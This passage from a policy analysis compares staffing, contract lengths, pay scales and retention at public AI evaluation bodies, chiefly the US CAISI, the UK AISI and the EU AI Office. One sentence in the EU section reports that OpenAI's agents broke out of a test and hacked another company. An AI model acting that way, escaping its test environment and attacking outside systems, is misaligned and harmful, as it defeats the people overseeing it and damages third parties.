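With staff on two-year terms, a one-year hiring pause halves the team without any dismissals. A government could therefore shrink CAISI quietly by leaving its careers page as it was on 30 September.

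Frequent changes of director strengthen the case for permanent staff. When a centre has three directors in four months, the newest depends on others to explain the agreements with companies, the private tests and the reasons for past decisions. Permanent staff can also better maintain CAISI's common scale. A visitor near the end of a tour may be looking for a job at one of the companies whose models the team is testing.

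Permanent jobs also have weaknesses. They protect scientists only after probation, as NIST's staff found in 2025, and permanent employees can still resign when the work changes. A core team that stays for ten years may grow attached to its old tests, and regularly bringing in visiting experts is a good remedy.

CAISI could combine permanent posts with fixed terms, and would mostly have to choose who gets the special salaries. It could keep perhaps ten permanent specialists to run the scale, maintain the private tests and train newcomers, and fill its other posts with people on four-year terms. The permanent specialists need the higher pay most, because they would give up outside salaries for much longer than people on fixed terms. NIST could also end the permanent specialists' probation after one year.

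Neither H.R. 9363 nor S. 3952 reserves any of the expert posts for permanent staff. H.R. 9363 would require its yearly report to Congress to cover how to recruit and retain people through temporary assignments and fellowships. It would also let the Commerce Secretary give all 15 special salaries to people who planned to leave after two years.

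## AI evaluation bodies in the European Union, Asia and Canada

The European Union tests AI models through its AI Office, a part of the European Commission that opened in 2024 to enforce the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to run its own evaluations and demand access to the most advanced models, and it can fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover if they refuse (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). AISI and CAISI lack these legal powers.

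A recruit in Brussels therefore depends less on the companies' goodwill than one in London. However, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a *New York Times* finding that the Act generally exempts tests done before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the office could act when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company in July. The office also offers its evaluators less attractive employment terms than AISI does.

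### How many people the AI Office has

In an article for European Business Review, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, put the EU AI Office's staff at about 85 in late 2024, with some 30 working on the AI Act. By September 2025 the office had more than 125 people and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which would have brought the total to at least 160. But in 2026, some months after that deadline, the Commission told Parliament that the office had just over 140, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Either recruitment fell behind or new staff were partly replacing people who had left.

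The Commission said in its reply that the AI safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, whereas Stan gave 36 for the unit that evaluates models. Vacancies or support staff could explain the difference. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined 71 for the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance. So about half the enforcement staff work in the testing unit, and the office as a whole has fewer technical staff than AISI.

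### One year at a time, for six years at most

The European Commission describes temporary agents as people who perform highly specialised tasks, and contract agents as people who do manual or administrative work or add capacity in specialised fields when permanent officials are not available. The AI Office has recruited its technology specialists as contract agents, a category the EU created in 2004, although a test designer sounds more like a temporary agent by those definitions.

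In its latest call, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the European Commission expects to offer about 40 contract posts during 2027. The hires would include technology specialists to build and run evaluations, as well as lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to six years in total. It can also postpone or cancel the recruitment, depending on the EU budget.

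In addition to the six-year limit, temporary and contract agents may work for the Commission for at most seven years in any twelve, according to slides by U4U, a union of EU staff. An evaluator who joins in January 2027 and uses all six years could therefore work one more year in a temporary post, until January 2034. After that, the evaluator would have to win a permanent post through a competition, move to another EU body, or wait until about 2039 to return.

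If everyone on a team serves exactly six years and start dates are evenly spaced, the team loses a sixth of its staff each year, and half of its members have at least three years' service. If another 10 per cent leave early each year, that share falls to about 42 per cent, which is still far higher than on a team with two-year terms. However, a body that uses a common scale to compare models over a decade would still lose, within that decade, every non-permanent employee who had worked on the scale's first version.

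The limit seems to come from the AI Office's legal form. Contract agents can get indefinite contracts in EU "offices, agencies, delegations or representations", according to the European Commission's *Administrative Assistant* (2026), another AI Office vacancy notice. Despite its name, the AI Office is a directorate of a Commission department, and the 2026 call offers only fixed-term contracts. If the EU moved its model testing into an agency, it could offer evaluators permanent contracts without changing its staff law. But the Commission holds the enforcement powers, so the move would separate the people who test a model from the people who can act on the result.

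### Pay by years and by family

A contract agent's entry grade, for those with a degree, depends on years of experience. The table combines the entry grades in the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025) with the July 2025 salaries in Fusion for Energy's *Remuneration* (2025). Both are EU bodies, and the Commission probably uses the same grading.

| Experience | Entry grade | Basic pay per month | Basic pay per year |
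|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 13 | €4,449 | €53,400 |
| 5 to 17 years | 14 | €5,034 | €60,400 |
| 17 years or more | 16 | €6,445 | €77,300 |

Engineers who have spent six years training models start on the same salary as those who have spent sixteen, and so do lawyers with the same experience. Allowances are added according to family circumstances. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring* gives examples of monthly take-home pay for the 2024 recruitment round. A specialist with two years' experience who moved to Brussels and lived with a partner would receive about €4,180, and one with more than five years' experience about €4,670. With two children under six, the more experienced specialist would receive about €6,170, an increase about three times as large as the one for extra experience.

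EU staff pay little tax, so comparing gross salaries makes Brussels pay look worse than it is. AISI's lowest technical salary, £65,000, leaves about £4,000 (roughly €4,600) a month after income tax and national insurance, but before pension contributions. Its highest, £145,000, leaves about €8,400. A childless specialist with six years' experience would therefore take home about as much in Brussels as someone on AISI's lowest technical salary, while a parent of two would take home considerably more. EU salaries also rise with a yearly update. The published contract-agent rates rose by 3 per cent between April and July 2025, whereas AISI's top salary has not changed since at least that April.

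The Commission can already pay evaluators more by hiring them as temporary agents, who are on the same salary scale as permanent officials. The European Union's *2025 annual update of the remuneration and pensions of the officials* (2025) sets starting pay at grade AD 12 at €14,604 a month. That is about €175,000 a year, slightly more than AISI's ceiling and taxed more lightly. The European Commission (2013) reserved temporary-agent contracts for specialised posts and temporary needs, and limited them to four years with one extension of up to two years. It amended the rules in July 2025. The EU budget limits how many temporary agents the Commission may employ, which probably explains why the AI Office relies on contract agents. Giving the best test designers a few of these posts would raise their pay a great deal but would not let them stay longer.

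### Months of waiting

Candidates for the 2027 posts had to register in an EU-wide database and declare their interest by 8 September 2026. When a post falls vacant, the Commission searches the database for the best matches and may invite them to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Someone who applied at the deadline and got one of the last posts of 2027 would have waited fifteen months, whereas AISI said specialists expect to wait a week or so.

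Transformer reported that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Recruits to the AI Office must also be EU citizens, and informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities further narrows the choice. Siddhi Pal, of the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent was very small even if the office could hire more, and that many of them moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris. AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for most technical roles, including the Europeans the AI Office wants.

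The office had the most trouble filling its senior posts. When it opened, it had no chief scientific adviser or head of the safety unit, and Agence Europe did not expect an announcement before the summer (*Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office*, 2024). Matthieu Delescluse became head of the safety unit in December 2025, a year and a half after the office opened. He had two decades' experience in digital policy, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*.

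The EU AI Office's lead scientific adviser was to lead its scientific approach and focus on testing, according to an advertisement quoted by Euronews (2025). The Commission first looked among its own staff and those of other EU institutions but found nobody suitable (MLex, *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up*). By the summer of 2026, about two years after the office opened, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on verifying that automated systems behave as intended (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*).

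The long search for an adviser suggests that an EU career produces few senior AI scientists, as one would expect if specialists must leave after six or seven years. During the search, the first evaluators had no senior scientist to judge their work. The office hired well at lower levels, however. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and its safety unit hired Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI.

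### Borrowed experts

The Commission can also borrow staff from national governments. Under the European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2025), the loan initially lasts 24 months. The home employer keeps paying the salary, and the Commission may add an allowance. The home employer must normally be a public administration or an international organisation, but the Commission may make exceptions for universities and research institutes. Companies cannot take part, as in the American loan scheme. This vacancy was for a policy job in the office's innovation unit, so it does not show whether the office borrows testers.

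Time on loan does not count toward the seven-year limit, according to a 2019 decision by EFSA, the EU's food safety agency. A tester from a national laboratory could spend two years in Brussels on loan and then six as a contract agent, and this eight-year total is the longest stretch that a non-permanent evaluator could easily arrange. But the home employer sets the salary during the loan, so two experts doing the same work may be paid very differently, and neither gets a market rate unless their home employer pays one.

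In June 2026 the Commission also appointed a panel of 60 outside experts to advise on general-purpose models for two-year terms (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). The panel gives the office current knowledge at low cost. It can warn that a test is badly designed, but permanent staff or contract agents have to fix the test.

### Departures and demands for more staff

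Transformer found from LinkedIn profiles that at least two people had moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025. If both were among the 27 technology specialists, about 7 per cent of that group had gone to one rival employer within a year or so. However, Transformer did not describe their jobs, and its count leaves out people who went elsewhere. Bertuzzi also mentioned a recent departure that would lead to further leadership changes. These reports are too scattered to support a turnover rate, but they do show that public evaluation bodies recruit from one another. When an evaluator moves from Brussels to London, the AI Office loses their experience, though governments as a whole keep it.

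Members of the European Parliament have focused on staff numbers. Voss argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units needed at least 200 people, and in autumn 2026 he complained that enforcement was still "not on the level" he wanted. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported an expansion of 38 people, close to the 40 posts in the Commission's call. In September 2026 eight think tanks asked the Commission to increase the enforcement team from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

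Meeting that demand would take growth of about 45 per cent a year. Even if nobody left, only a third of the team in 2030 would have more than three years' service, and with 10 per cent turnover only about a quarter would. A larger team is probably worth having anyway, since 36 people cannot examine every model that the Act covers. But the experienced evaluators would spend much of their time training newcomers as their own six-year limits approached.

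### Institutes inside other institutions

Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada placed their AI safety institutes in or alongside institutions that already employed researchers or technical staff. The choice of host determines much of an evaluator's career before the institute starts hiring.

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, and drew on several ministries and agencies for its work. Staff on loan take their knowledge with them when they leave, but how much the institute loses depends on who lent them. An official who returns to a ministry after two years of testing can read test reports critically and may become a useful ally. An engineer who returns to a technology company may take knowledge of private tests there, so it would make sense to keep company engineers away from those tests.

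Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2024. As in India's cells, research staff on grants have the least secure jobs. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory. A large laboratory can move an evaluator to another project when one kind of test becomes obsolete, and take the person back later. This flexibility is good for the employee but makes retention harder to measure, because if five testers move to a robotics group in the same laboratory, the institute loses them but the laboratory's turnover is zero.

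Canada launched its institute in November 2024 and divided the research between the National Research Council, the government's main laboratory organisation, and CIFAR, a research charity that funds academics. The council has separate grades for research officers, so an evaluator there could be promoted as a scientist on a career ladder that long predates the institute. The ladder would suit evaluators only if its promotion panels gave credit for confidential tests, and UKRI's merit scheme would have the same problem.

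### The bodies side by side

| Body | Employer | Usual contract | Pay rule | Published retention data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Government department | Two years for senior technical recruits in 2025 | Civil service base plus technical allowance | Headcounts only |
| US CAISI | NIST | Up to four years in recent advertisements | NIST pay bands | |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | One year, extendable to six | Grade set by experience, plus family allowances | Headcounts only |
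| India | Partner universities, companies and agencies | Set by each partner | Set by each partner | |
| Japan | Public agency, with staff from ministries | | | |
| Singapore | University | | | |
| South Korea | Public research institute | | | |
| Canada | National laboratory and academic partners | | | |

Blank cells mark terms missing from this comparison, though the bodies may well have published some of them. The three bodies with known terms of their own usually hire evaluators on fixed-term contracts.

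The table cannot show which design keeps people best, and even complete data could not show this yet. The eight bodies differ in pay, contracts, funding, nationality rules, city and political circumstances. AISI is the only one with a separate technical allowance, but it would have a one-in-eight chance of having the lowest turnover even if allowances had no effect. Most of the bodies opened in 2023 or 2024, so few of their staff have reached the end of a contract, and the body with the lowest turnover might just be the one that hired most recently.

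Following people who joined at the same time would be more informative than comparing yearly rates. The AI Office could publish how many of its 27 technology specialists from 2024 remain at the end of 2027, and AISI could do the same for the 15 senior recruits it appointed in mid-2025. Both groups are small, but a difference as large as 22 of 27 staying against 5 of 15 would be unlikely to be due to chance. Contract length could still explain it, so both bodies would also need to publish how many people left before their contracts ended and how many were offered a renewal.
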